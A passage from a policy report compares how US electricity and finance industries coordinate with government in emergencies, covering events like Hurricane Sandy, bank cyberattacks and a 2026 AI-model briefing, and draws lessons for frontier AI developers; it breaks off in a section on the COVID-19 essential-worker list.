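In October 2010 the advisory panel urged the White House to open talks with the heads of electricity and nuclear companies about rare but very damaging events. A group of chief executives met the secretaries of energy and homeland security in July 2012 and received a classified briefing that September. By January 2013 they had a standing committee that was due to meet the deputy secretaries every quarter, according to a history by the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC, 2017). That committee became the ESCC, which adopted a charter on 5 August 2013.

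The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council's current charter, *Electricity Sub-Sector Coordinating Council Charter* (2023), provides for 27 members. Investor-owned companies and their trade association, the Edison Electric Institute (EEI), hold 14 seats. Publicly owned utilities and their associations have five, customer-owned cooperatives and their associations have five, Canadian companies have two, and the clean power industry has one. The heads of the trade associations choose the members, who have no term limits. Duane Highley was a co-chair in 2017 as head of an Arkansas cooperative, and he sat on the executive committee in April 2026 as head of another cooperative, Tri-State.

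The council used to be broader. The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council's *Electricity Sub-Sector Coordinating Council Charter* (2013) gave it 30 members, including the regional grid operators, which balance supply and demand over large areas, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the industry's binding reliability standards and can fine the owners on the council. The 2023 charter lists both only as possible advisers without a vote.

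Staff from the three main trade associations make up the secretariat of the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC). The council's April 2026 brochure names seven of them, including Adrienne Lotto, who defended CIPAC before Congress. The charter describes the ESCC as a "non-advocacy" body, but all three associations lobby the government, so keeping the council's work separate from lobbying depends on staff who work for both the council and the associations.

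The government's side of the partnership is also senior. The energy sector's government coordinating council (GCC) includes the National Security Council, the intelligence director's office and Canadian agencies, according to CISA's *Energy Sector*. The Department of Energy also has an office for energy security and emergencies, with 32 programmes. The office's new director, Andrew McClure, said in September 2026 that AI was among its top three priorities, MeriTalk reported.

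### How the council works in an emergency

The ESCC can act without waiting for an official to declare an emergency. Its three co-chairs normally give members ten business days' notice of a meeting, but they can call one at short notice to prepare for or respond to an event of national significance. In 2024 the leaders of the ESCC and the GCC began meeting on 25 September, before Hurricane Helene came ashore, according to the Department of Energy's *Readout of Energy Secretary Granholm and Deputy Secretary Turk's Conversation* (2024).

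The Edison Electric Institute's *Historic Storms, Historic Responses* (2018) describes the daily calls that industry and government hold at several levels during a large storm. Utility managers compare damage and available crews. Industry representatives speak to the Department of Energy's emergency staff, and press officers from both sides agree on what to tell the public. The chief executives hold separate calls with senior officials. The industry also joins calls that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and DHS run for businesses in general.

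Chief executives are most useful when the lower levels cannot settle a dispute. They may have to agree with officials on which facilities should get power back first or who should receive scarce equipment. They may also have to choose between investigation and repair, for example when FBI agents want to preserve a control computer as evidence after a cyberattack but the utility needs to wipe and restart it.

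The ESCC Playbook sets out the roles of the council's members and of the organisations that run and repair the grid, in normal times and in a crisis. The industry tests these arrangements in exercises. In November 2015 more than 4,400 people from over 360 organisations took part in GridEx III, a simulated attack on the grid, and 32 executives and senior officials worked through widespread outages in a separate session. In June 2017, two months before Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston, the Department of Energy ran an exercise about a major hurricane hitting the Houston area.

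The electricity ISAC (E-ISAC), which NERC runs, manages a programme that looks for patterns of attack across the industry. The companies and the Department of Energy jointly fund the programme. In 2015 the ESCC formed a committee of industry leaders to advise the E-ISAC on how to analyse and deliver warnings faster. During a crisis the chief executives receive the E-ISAC's information along with reports on repair crews, spare equipment and public messages, according to the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council's *ESCC Overview* (2019).

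Mutual assistance, under which utilities lend each other crews, is much older than the council. EEI set up its formal programme in 1955, according to NEI Nuclear Notes (2012). When a storm does more damage than a utility's crews can repair, the utility asks its regional group for help. Other companies send line workers, tree cutters, engineers and trucks, and the receiving utility pays their costs. Publicly owned utilities and cooperatives have similar networks. Participation is voluntary. The ESCC helps with problems that need the government, such as getting convoys across state lines or finding fuel for them, but it does not assign the crews.

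### Hurricane Sandy, 2012

Hurricane Sandy came ashore near Atlantic City, New Jersey, on 29 October 2012. At the peak, more than 8.5 million customers in 21 states had no power, according to the Department of Energy's *Overview of Response to Hurricane Sandy-Nor'easter and Recommendations for Improvement* (2013). EEI told the department that 67,000 workers from 80 utilities had joined the repairs. Within two weeks they had restored power to 99 per cent of the customers whose buildings could still receive it.

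The ESCC did not yet exist in its present form when Hurricane Sandy struck, though it often cites the storm as part of its history. The industry had EEI's mutual assistance network and a few chief executives who had met two cabinet secretaries that July. EEI contacted the government in the days before the storm, according to Associations Now's *Power of A* (2013). The Department of Energy's *Energy Emergency Preparedness Quarterly* (2013) reported that Energy Secretary Steven Chu and his deputy then joined daily calls with the heads of the affected utilities.

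These calls produced results that mutual assistance alone probably would not have. FEMA gave an industry representative a place in its national response centre. Three federal power agencies sent 235 staff and about 200 pieces of equipment, some of it on military aircraft, and two of them had never helped investor-owned utilities in this kind of federal response. Officials also classed utility trucks as emergency vehicles for the first time, so the trucks could go to the front of fuel queues. The ASAE Foundation's *Joining Forces for Disaster Recovery* claims that having an EEI executive at FEMA "shaved days off" the response. The Department of Energy agreed that the arrangement gave repair crews better access to services, but it did not estimate the time saved.

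The department also found serious failures. Utilities across the region kept crews at home because they could not tell where the storm would do the most damage. Some state officials did not know how mutual assistance worked, which caused confusion as crews passed through. Electricity companies and oil and gas operators made repairs one after the other when they could have worked in parallel, which lengthened the recovery. Some utilities told communities very little, and one gave a repair date for a substation without saying which area it served.

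Sandy is the best documented of the four emergencies. The department took part in the response and relied partly on industry figures, so its review was not fully independent, but it criticised both the utilities and itself.

The Edison Electric Institute (EEI) board asked for a national system for sharing crews in January 2013 and approved one that September. If a disaster affects at least two regional groups and needs more workers than they can supply, EEI can pool all available crews from its members and divide them among the damaged utilities. The industry did not formally activate the system for Hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017, although it used the daily calls and other parts of it, according to EEI's *From Sandy to Today*.

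### The attack on Ukraine's grid, 2015

On 23 December 2015 attackers took over control systems at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. Crews restored power by going to substations and switching the equipment by hand. Staff from DHS, the Department of Energy, the FBI and NERC travelled to Ukraine to study the attack, and DHS published an account in February 2016 so that American operators could look for the same methods. The ESCC had no comparable part in this work.

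The ESCC made American utilities prepare. It asked grid experts to plan for running the system in a degraded state, for example by operating equipment by hand or deliberately splitting the grid into separate parts. It also started a cyber mutual assistance programme, which lets companies lend each other specialists after an attack on their computers. By April 2026 the programme had more than 190 members, serving over 85 per cent of American electricity and natural gas customers.

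Utilities could have planned for manual operation without a council, and some of the interest in doing so came from GridEx III, held a month before the attack. The council probably made more difference to cyber mutual assistance, because companies had to agree in advance to let outsiders into their systems, and their chief executives could make that promise. The evidence on both points comes from the ESCC itself. Its 2026 brochure gives the number of members in the programme but no example of a company that recovered from an attack with their help.

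### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, 2017

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and cut power to almost all of the island's roughly 1.5 million electricity customers. Mutual assistance normally starts when the damaged utility asks for it. The Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority, a publicly owned utility that was already bankrupt, did not ask the mainland network for help until the end of October. Instead it hired Whitefish Energy, a small company from Montana, under a contract worth up to $300 million, which it cancelled after a public outcry. The US Army Corps of Engineers managed much of the early repair work. The last customers did not get power back until August 2018.

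The ESCC had no way to start the mainland effort without that request. Three months before the storm, its roster included the heads of utilities in Hawaii and Canada but nobody from Puerto Rico. Once the request came, mainland utilities sent crews and managers, and the ESCC's contacts with the government may have helped with ships, housing and materials. But it is hard to find anything that happened only because of the council. The ESCC's 2026 brochure mentions Sandy in its section on natural disasters but does not mention Maria.

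Much of the delay had other causes. Crews could not drive to the island, the grid was in poor condition before the storm, and the bankrupt utility could not easily promise to pay the companies that came to help. The council's members were creditworthy companies with neighbouring territories, and they had little experience of any of these problems.

### Control rooms during COVID-19

A utility can send most of its office staff home in a pandemic, but the operators who balance the grid have to work at secure consoles. There are few such operators, and replacements need long training and a certificate. In March 2020 New York's grid operator had several dozen control-room and support staff live at its sites to keep them from catching the virus outside.

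The ESCC set up a team of more than 300 volunteers from electricity, gas and nuclear companies, the E-ISAC and the federal government. Within days the team produced a guide for keeping the grid running, and it eventually issued ten versions. Companies in other sectors adapted it for their own use. Daily Energy Insider's *ESCC crucial link between government, electric power industry during COVID-19 crisis* described the council as the focal point between the industry and agencies including the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services.

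Large grid operators would have protected their control rooms without the guide. It probably mattered more to small utilities, which did not have the staff to study the problem and write their own plans. It also saved the government from answering the same questions hundreds of times. The account of the team's work comes from the council and the trade press, and there is no outside study of how many utilities followed the advice. No American utility publicly reported cutting off customers because its control room was short of staff, but nobody knows how many would have done so without the guide. Federal guidance on essential workers and the utilities' own precautions also helped.

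### Emergency orders under the Federal Power Act

Unlike the ESCC, the secretary of energy can give utilities orders. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935, lets the secretary require almost any temporary change in how companies generate, transmit or deliver electricity during a war or emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026). The secretary can act without notice or a hearing. An order that conflicts with environmental rules can last at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it repeatedly. A company that breaks those rules to comply with an order is not liable, even if a court later overturns the order, according to the National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*.

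For decades the department used this power rarely, mostly for short emergencies. In September 2023, during a heatwave in Texas, it allowed one coal-fired and 16 gas-fired units to exceed pollution limits for four hours on each of two days. In such cases the grid operator asks for the order to get legal protection for running its plants harder. The order is compulsory, but it helps companies by giving them the immunity that the councils cannot offer.

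The National Law Review counted 21 orders between 1977 and 2024 and 61 in the roughly two years since. Some of the increase came from heatwaves and Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, which led to 20 orders. The department also began to order power plants to stay open. In May 2025, a week before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, it told the owner, Consumers Energy, and the regional grid operator to keep the plant available. Six more plants received similar orders. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the grid operators had requested any of these orders. According to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (2026), Consumers Energy put the cost of keeping Campbell available up to 30 June 2026 at $259 million, after deducting what the plant had earned.

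On 11 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington cancelled the first Campbell order. It held that section 202(c) covers threats to the grid that need an immediate response from the Department of Energy in particular. States normally decide whether plants should close, and the department had not shown that Michigan was failing to deal with an urgent danger. The court left room for orders about future dangers, such as a failing nuclear plant that would cause a serious outage in three years unless someone acted now. Its reasoning could threaten many of the other orders on plant closures, according to *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Benesch. The department still issued another order for Campbell on 13 November, citing a report on the previous winter's cold weather, and did not mention the ruling in its announcement.

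Section 202(c) now also reaches companies that are not utilities. During Winter Storm Fern the Department of Energy let grid operators call on backup generators at data centres and other large customers as a last resort, according to its *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). *Order No. 202-26-06* directed the generators' operators to comply, as well as the regional grid operator. The department issued similar orders in the summer, although the Congressional Research Service could not establish how often anyone had used the generators. An AI company that runs its own data centre could receive such an order, but it would cover the company's electricity supply and not its models.

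Congress added Section 215A to the act in December 2015, a few weeks before the attack in Ukraine. If the president declares a "grid security emergency" in writing because of a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm or a physical attack on the grid, the secretary can order grid operators and utilities to take emergency measures for up to 15 days at a time. Where time allows, the secretary must consult the ESCC first, which gives a voluntary council a formal role in emergency orders. The Department of Energy has prepared procedures and held training for using this authority in a cyber incident. As of November 2026 no president had publicly declared a grid security emergency, so nobody knows how well the consultation would work.

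### Which conditions hold for frontier AI developers

The ESCC depends on features of the electricity industry that would be hard to reproduce with a charter. Frontier AI developers share some of these features.

| Condition | Electricity | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Few large firms | Thousands of utilities, but three associations can pick a small group to speak for most of them | Holds: a handful of companies train the most capable models |
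| Shared physical interest | Companies run connected networks, and a failure can spread to neighbours | Mostly absent: each company runs its own models, though they share suppliers and some technical weaknesses |
| Mandatory reliability standards | NERC sets standards for the main grid and can fine companies that break them | Absent from federal law |
| Little direct competition | Most utilities that deliver power have a local monopoly | Absent: the companies compete for customers, researchers and computing power |

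The oil and gas industry shows how competition can discourage companies from helping each other recover. It belongs to the same critical infrastructure sector as electricity, has the same lead department and faced the same storm in 2012, but the Department of Energy found that oil and gas companies had nothing like the utilities' mutual assistance. The department blamed competition, antitrust law and uncertainty about whether mutual assistance could work in that industry, and it recommended that government lawyers set out which kinds of cooperation the law allows. A utility in Ohio loses no customers when it helps one in New Jersey recover, but a petrol supplier may lose sales when it helps a rival reopen a fuel depot. An AI developer could likewise lose business by helping a competitor get its models back online.

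Mandatory standards also make cooperation easier. NERC's rules set a minimum level of security for the companies that run the main grid, and state regulators generally let utilities recover reasonable costs from customers. The ESCC can therefore discuss emergencies without first agreeing on who should pay for basic precautions. Frontier AI developers would have to negotiate basic precautions among themselves, and a company that spent more on them than its rivals could fall behind.

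AI developers have some common interests that could support a council. A technique that gets past the safeguards of one company's model may also work on others, and a serious accident at one company could bring new regulation for all of them. These interests give companies a reason to share warnings, but less reason to lend each other staff, equipment or money.

Utilities also get regular practice at helping each other, because storms damage some part of the grid every year. Outages are visible to everyone, and a line worker from one company can usually repair another's lines. A failure inside an AI company may be visible only to that company, and an outside engineer would need access to trade secrets to help. The electricity industry's closest model for AI is cyber mutual assistance, in which companies also let outside specialists into sensitive systems. Utilities agreed to this after decades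 of lending each other crews, and they mostly do not compete with one another.

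## Finance: an industry council, a regulators' committee and an information centre

Although they compete with each other, American financial firms have cooperated on security for longer than firms in most critical infrastructure sectors. Three bodies do most of this work. The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC) represents the industry to the government. The Treasury chairs the Financial and Banking Information Infrastructure Committee (FBIIC), which brings the regulators together. The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) passes warnings between firms. Almost every firm involved also has a regulator that can inspect its systems and demand reports. No federal agency has that power over frontier AI developers, so finance is a useful case for studying how much cooperation depends on regulatory power.

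### Origins and division of labour

FS-ISAC opened in 1999, a year after a directive from President Clinton encouraged industries to set up information-sharing centres. FS-ISAC's *Who we are* describes it as a member-driven not-for-profit. Its members are regulated financial firms and their trade associations. American banks and credit unions with assets under $1 billion can choose to receive only the most serious alerts.

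The attacks of 11 September 2001 cut communications in lower Manhattan and closed the New York Stock Exchange until the following Monday. The financial regulators then formed the Financial and Banking Information Infrastructure Committee (FBIIC). It is responsible for secure communications between the agencies in an emergency, according to its *Mission and History*, and for ensuring that each agency has enough staff cleared to read classified information. Its 18 members include the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and associations of state supervisors. Their staff meet every month and their heads three times a year, according to FBIIC.

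The government prompted the finance industry to form its council. In May 2002 the Treasury appointed Rhonda MacLean, a Bank of America security executive, to coordinate the sector, and she became the council's first chair (ASIS International, 2003). The founders met that June, and 23 organisations set up the FSSCC as a company in March 2003, according to CU Times' *Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council Made Legal* (2003).

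Under the FSSCC's *Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council Charter* (2020), only trade associations and firms the government considers systemically important can vote, though other firms can join. Each voting member sends up to three delegates chosen by its senior executive, whereas the electricity council reserves its seats for chief executives. The full FSSCC meets the government three times a year. It works mostly on policy, such as a data protection framework it agreed with the regulators.

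FS-ISAC handles daily operations and also keeps the council's records. Its senior staff have served as the council's executive director, so the people who send out warnings may also help write the industry's position on a new rule.

FBIIC also serves as the sector's government coordinating council (GCC), under the *Financial Services Sector Government Coordinating Council Charter* (2025), which a Treasury official signed on 12 November 2024. The charter relied on CIPAC for any joint meeting at which firms and regulators were to agree on recommendations, but DHS abolished CIPAC in March 2025. Finance probably lost less than other sectors, because banks still had to talk to their supervisors individually and FS-ISAC had never needed CIPAC to pass information between firms.

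### The first hours of an incident

If a regional bank finds that intruders have entered its network through a flaw in its remote-access software, it can send the technical traces to FS-ISAC. Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, automated checks confirm that the submission came from a member, then extract details such as the internet addresses the intruders used and compare them with other intelligence. FS-ISAC alerts other members, who can search their own records for the same addresses. The alert does not name the bank unless the bank agrees.

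Under the Traffic Light Protocol, every piece of information carries a colour label that limits how far recipients may share it.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the original recipients, whom the source specifies |
| Amber | Staff of the recipient's firm who need to know, and service providers bound to protect it |
| Green | Other firms, trusted government bodies and infrastructure operators, but not through public channels |
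| White | Anyone |

Information without a label counts as amber. A bank that receives an amber alert is not allowed to forward it to its regulator unless a subpoena or another legal order requires it to.

When FS-ISAC learns of an incident, it opens an amber chat channel for all members at the same time as it sends alerts, according to its *Incident Response*. It can also open a private red channel for the firms that the attackers have hit, and it may hold a call at short notice with speakers who have direct knowledge of the attack. In a crisis, it can use members' registered emergency contact details to reach people who are not watching the chat.

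Two FS-ISAC staff act as liaisons to CISA's operations centre and help pass government warnings to members. FS-ISAC shares a member's submissions with officials only if the member allows it, and it removes the member's name. Regulators cannot use FS-ISAC's channels, except for authorised staff who need the information to protect their own agency's systems.

Regulators learn of the attack separately, because since 2022 a bank has had to notify its main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious incident has occurred. FS-ISAC's *All-Hazards Framework* (2019), the centre's crisis guide, leaves such duties in place. The regulators can compare reports through FBIIC, whose charter commits it to work with the FSSCC on a joint approach to incidents. Regulators and industry may have to agree on what to tell the public, because a careless statement about one bank can lead customers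 of other banks to withdraw money.

The guide advises firms and officials to agree in advance on when an event becomes a crisis. They can consider how many firms it has disrupted, whether other sectors depend on the damaged service and whether the failure could spread. FS-ISAC tests these arrangements in its Steel Resolve exercise, in which firms carry out their procedures in real time during a simulated attack on a global financial institution, according to FS-ISAC's *Resilience*.

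### The denial-of-service attacks of 2012 and 2013

A denial-of-service attack sends a website so much traffic that its customers cannot reach it. On 18 September 2012 a group calling itself the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters announced attacks on American banks, starting with Bank of America. FS-ISAC raised its threat level from "elevated" to "high" the next day. Within ten days the websites of JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, US Bancorp and PNC had also slowed down or failed.

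The attacks came in waves until mid-2013. The Justice Department later charged seven Iranians who worked for companies linked to the Revolutionary Guards. The indictment, unsealed in March 2016, described attacks on 46 victims, most of them financial firms, on at least 176 days since late 2011. Traffic reached about 140 gigabits a second. Hundreds of thousands of customers at times could not reach their accounts online, and the victims spent tens of millions of dollars defending themselves.

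Sharing information was unusually useful here because the attackers used the same hijacked web servers against one bank after another. A bank attacked on Tuesday could give its competitors the servers' addresses before Wednesday. DHS supplied more addresses, and the State Department asked more than a hundred countries to help remove the malicious software. Classified information reached the banks more slowly. The FBI gave bank staff temporary clearances for a secret video briefing on the attackers in the spring of 2013, about seven months after the first wave.

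None of this stopped the campaign, which ended when the attackers gave up. The banks became better at keeping their sites running, but they had also bought more capacity and hired companies to filter the traffic. No public study separates the effect of the shared information from that of the spending.

### The ransomware attack on ICBC's broker-dealer, 2023

On 8 November 2023, ransomware disabled systems at ICBC Financial Services in New York, a subsidiary of China's largest bank that settled US Treasury trades for other traders. The firm disconnected the damaged systems and reported the attack to the police and federal authorities. It could then no longer send settlement instructions electronically to BNY Mellon, the bank at the centre of Treasury settlement. Press reports described a messenger carrying the instructions across Manhattan on a USB stick.

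By Thursday the securities industry's trade association had warned its members, and traders were sending business through other clearing firms. ICBC said it had settled Wednesday's Treasury trades and Thursday's short-term loans against Treasury bonds. But the New York firm temporarily owed BNY Mellon about $9 billion, many times its own capital, and the Chinese parent had to send money to cover the debt. Thursday's auction of $24 billion in 30-year Treasury bonds drew weak demand, and traders disagreed about whether the attack was partly to blame.

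The most important help was the parent's money, BNY Mellon's manual processing and competitors' capacity for extra trades. Fast warnings let other firms redirect their business, but nobody has publicly described the official councils playing a special part in the rescue.

The attack also showed the limits of warnings, which can alert a firm to a flaw but can't make the firm fix it. The software company Citrix had released a fix for a serious flaw on 10 October, and eight days later CISA listed the flaw as one that attackers were already using. A security researcher reported that one of ICBC's servers still lacked the fix shortly before the attack.

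### The CrowdStrike outage, 2024

At 12:09 a.m. Eastern time on Friday 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its software and kept them from restarting normally. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had already failed. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

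Staff or customers at some banks could not log in, though the main American stock exchanges and the Federal Reserve's payment systems kept working. Airlines and hospitals were disrupted more severely. Parametrix, a company that models the cost of outages for insurers, estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion, of which banks lost a little over $1.1 billion.

FS-ISAC's secrecy rules mattered little in this case because CrowdStrike published the repair instructions for everyone. In the first hours, banks mainly needed to know that they were not under attack and which of their partners could still make payments. The centre's crisis guide provides for this by advising firms to bring in affected suppliers and report whether transactions can go through. There is no public measure of how much the industry's own calls shortened the disruption.

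The fault began at a supplier, CrowdStrike, and supervisors have less influence over suppliers than over banks. An examiner could ask each bank why it depended on one security product and how it would operate without that product, but would have found it much harder to ask CrowdStrike how it tested its updates.

### Claude Mythos and the bank chiefs, 2026

In April 2026 the danger was an AI model that could find software flaws faster than the software's owners could repair them. Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, said Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. The company gave access only to selected technology and finance firms, including JPMorgan Chase, so they could secure their systems before similar models became widely available.

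On Tuesday 7 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of systemically important banks to the Treasury in Washington. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) named the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo as present. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure that the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions.

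Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, but the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on Fox News, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). He said the bankers had been in town that day for other meetings. Many were there for the Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest lenders.

Nothing in the press accounts suggests that Bessent and Powell went through the FSSCC or FS-ISAC. They dealt directly with chief executives, as cabinet secretaries do with the electricity council during a big storm. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a legal analysis in the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes the meeting as a private briefing for five banks. CIPAC no longer existed and ANCHOR-CI had not yet replaced it, but the officials probably needed neither because they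 were warning the banks, not asking for collective advice.

A private briefing for the largest banks is quick, but the United States has thousands of smaller banks, many of which use the same software. Canada's central bank met that country's major banks and other financial firms that Friday. In the United States, smaller banks had to rely on their regulators, their suppliers and FS-ISAC. It is not publicly known what FS-ISAC told them that week, or whether the Washington meeting led any bank to fix anything sooner.

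The regular channels had been working on a different part of the problem, how banks should use AI safely. The Treasury, the FSSCC and FBIIC had set up joint groups on AI, according to the Treasury's *Financial Services Sector Risk Management Plan*. In March 2026, three weeks before the Mythos meeting, the Treasury announced that it would publish six resources from a joint AI initiative with industry and regulators. CDO Magazine's *Treasury Concludes Public-Private AI Initiative to Bolster Financial Sector Cybersecurity* (2026) lists subjects such as governance, fraud prevention and digital identity. This advice would not have prepared a bank for a sudden flood of newly discovered flaws.

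Bessent stayed involved. Threats to the payment systems had helped draw him into AI policy, according to Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, and banks feared an outage that would leave them unable to send money. In July the government launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, with the Treasury as its manager, CyberScoop reported. In three months, officials had moved from an improvised meeting with a few banks to a standing channel that was also open to other industries.

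### Sheltered Harbor

The industry built its best-known safeguard before anyone needed it. Between 2014 and 2016, banks and officials held more than a dozen exercises on cyberattacks, which raised the possibility of an attack destroying both a bank's records and its backups. The bank's customers would be unable to see or use their money, and people with accounts at other banks might rush to withdraw theirs. Deposit insurance protects customers' money if a bank fails, but it does not help the bank find out how much each customer had.

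The industry started Sheltered Harbor in 2015 and runs it through a subsidiary of FS-ISAC. Every night, each participating bank or broker copies its essential account data into a format that all participants share. It encrypts the copy and stores it in a vault that nobody can alter and that is cut off from its own network. If an attack disables the bank and its normal backups, the bank or a prearranged partner can load the data onto another system and give customers basic access to their accounts. Participants also plan this switch in advance and can obtain a certificate after an outside check.

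Banks would find it almost impossible to agree on a common format during a crisis. They keep their records in many different ways, and a partner could not learn an unfamiliar bank's system over a weekend. Competitors had to settle the details beforehand and pay for a facility that most of them would never use.

No bank is publicly known to have restored its accounts from a vault, so only exercises and certification support the claim that the method works. It also protects against a limited range of problems. It would not have helped ICBC's New York firm, which had trouble settling bond trades for professional traders, or restarted the computers that CrowdStrike's update disabled.

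### How much depends on the power to examine banks

Some of the cooperation looks like a response to supervision. In December 2012, during the denial-of-service attacks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told them to report such attacks to it and suggested they consider joining an information-sharing body such as FS-ISAC. In November 2014 the council through which bank regulators agree on common standards recommended that institutions of every size join FS-ISAC. The following March it told banks to prepare for malicious software that destroys data, the danger Sheltered Harbor addresses. A bank could legally ignore the advice to join FS-ISAC, but its managers knew an examiner would soon visit and might ask about it.

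Supervisors can also make poor security expensive. They can order a bank to correct weaknesses and restrict its business until it does. Bloomberg noted that regulators have required banks to hold capital against operational risks, including cyberattacks. When the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair invite five bank chiefs to a meeting at short notice, the chiefs have strong reasons to attend, regardless of their views on the subject.

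But FS-ISAC, the information centre at the core of this system, excludes supervisors. It opened well before regulators recommended it, and its members share information with competitors partly because the rules keep that information from officials who could punish them. Banks also gain from sharing because criminals who attack one bank usually try others. Supervision seems to have persuaded more firms to join and to have set a minimum standard of security, but firms need protection from supervisors to share information frankly.

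The government's joint bodies are much weaker than its individual regulators. FBIIC decides by consensus and cannot order a bank to do anything. If members disagree, its charter allows the Treasury to go ahead alone without using the other agencies' names.

The clearest evidence of the Treasury's weakness as the sector's lead agency comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) found that the Treasury was not adequately tracking how well the sector was reducing its cyber risks. It recommended that the department track the industry's progress and include measures of success in its plan for the sector. The Treasury replied that it had limited ability to demand data from commercial firms, according to Nextgov's *Treasury needs better cybersecurity tracking* (2020).

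GAO had already asked the Treasury for such measures in 2015, and the request was still open in June 2026. GAO's *Treasury Priority Recommendations* described the current sector plan as out of date and without ways to measure progress. Finance has some of the most closely supervised companies in the country, but the Treasury still cannot show whether the voluntary work makes the sector safer. This is partly because examiners collect a great deal of information about each bank but must keep most of it confidential.

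The Gold Eagle clearinghouse has brought bank supervision and voluntary information sharing closer together. A bank that reports a flaw may be admitting that it used the faulty software, and the OCC, which regulates banks, is part of the Treasury, which runs the clearinghouse. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that reports could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The 2015 information-sharing law limits how regulators can use such reports, but only while Congress keeps renewing it. Not reporting could also become risky. Mondaq's *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*, written for financial firms, says bank regulators may eventually look at whether a bank takes part or at least considers the clearinghouse's information.

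Another drawback of compulsory reporting is that it puts many banks' secrets in a few government systems. After breaches at the Treasury and the OCC, four financial trade groups wrote to Bessent asking regulators to follow the security practices they expect of banks, according to Banking Exchange's *Banking Groups Urge Treasury to Strengthen Cybersecurity*. In late 2026 the Treasury's financial crimes unit took some systems offline after another intrusion, and members of Congress questioned four bank regulators about their own defences the following week. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reported that all four assured lawmakers they were doing everything they could.

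### What frontier AI developers would lack

Frontier AI developers could copy much of FS-ISAC without a new law, including its colour labels, its chat channels and its rule that nothing goes to the government without the source's consent. Anonymous alerts would be harder to copy. FS-ISAC has thousands of members, so an alert about an unnamed bank reveals little. If five or six companies ran a similar centre, each could often guess which other company had reported a problem, so a company might prefer to stay silent.

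AI developers would also have no reason to join a council except goodwill. A bank that shares nothing with its competitors must still report a serious incident to its regulator within 36 hours, and examiners can later check whether the report was complete. No federal examiner can enter an AI company and compare its records of a model's dangerous behaviour with what it disclosed. An AI council would therefore depend on its members to decide what counted as an incident and whether to mention it.

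Bessent and Powell had authority or influence over every bank at the Mythos meeting, but they could not examine Anthropic in the same way. The company had talked to US officials about the model before its limited release, and Hassett said it had agreed to hold back public release until officials had "figured everything out". Officials learned about the danger because the company chose to tell them. Another developer could have chosen not to, and there was no supervisor to notice.

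Bank regulators do have indirect power over some AI companies. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets them examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks. In late 2026 the OCC published a framework for supervising how banks use AI. An examiner could ask a bank how it would cope if its AI supplier failed, and in some cases could examine the supplier's work for the bank. Neither power would give regulators general authority over how a developer trains its models or how it responds when a model behaves dangerously in its own laboratory.

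## COVID-19: the federal list of essential workers

In March 2020 state governors began closing businesses and telling people to stay at home to slow the spread of COVID-19. They also had to decide who should keep going to work. CISA had no authority over that decision, but on 19 March it published a list of essential jobs that officials could use, based loosely on the critical infrastructure sectors. Many states wrote the list into their orders. According to CISA's *Guidance on the Essential Critical Infrastructure Workforce* (2020), the list covered about 90 million people by December. That is more than half the number on American payrolls before the pandemic.

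### From sectors to jobs

On 16 March President Trump issued guidance telling people in critical infrastructure industries, as DHS defined them, that they had "a special responsibility" to keep their normal work schedule. The department's definition covered systems and sectors, such as food and agriculture, rather than jobs, so a governor could not tell from it whether to exempt a farm vet, a supermarket cashier or a worker at a milk carton factory.

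CISA filled the gap in three days with a list of essential workers. Krebs (2020), the agency's director, wrote in the covering memorandum that CISA had worked with other federal agencies and the private sector, and CISA said in the attached guidance that it had also consulted state and local officials. Some entries read as if specialists had written them. The electricity entry included staff at "blackstart" facilities, which can restart a grid after a blackout without outside power, and the food distribution entry included "blockchain managers". CISA described the list as deliberately "overly inclusive" and gave an email address for feedback.

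Version 2.0 came out nine days later and was much longer. Its 17 headings did not match the 16 sectors. For example, hygiene products had a heading, but dams and nuclear reactors did not. In *Essential Business Designations Expanded by Federal Advisory Memo*, the law firm Fisher Phillips attributed the growth to a week of input from business groups.

| Version | Date | Main features |
|---|---|---|
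| 1.0 | 19 March 2020 | Covered health, food, energy, water, transport, communications and other basic services |
| 2.0 | 28 March 2020 | Added headings for commercial facilities, housing and hygiene; added gun shops |
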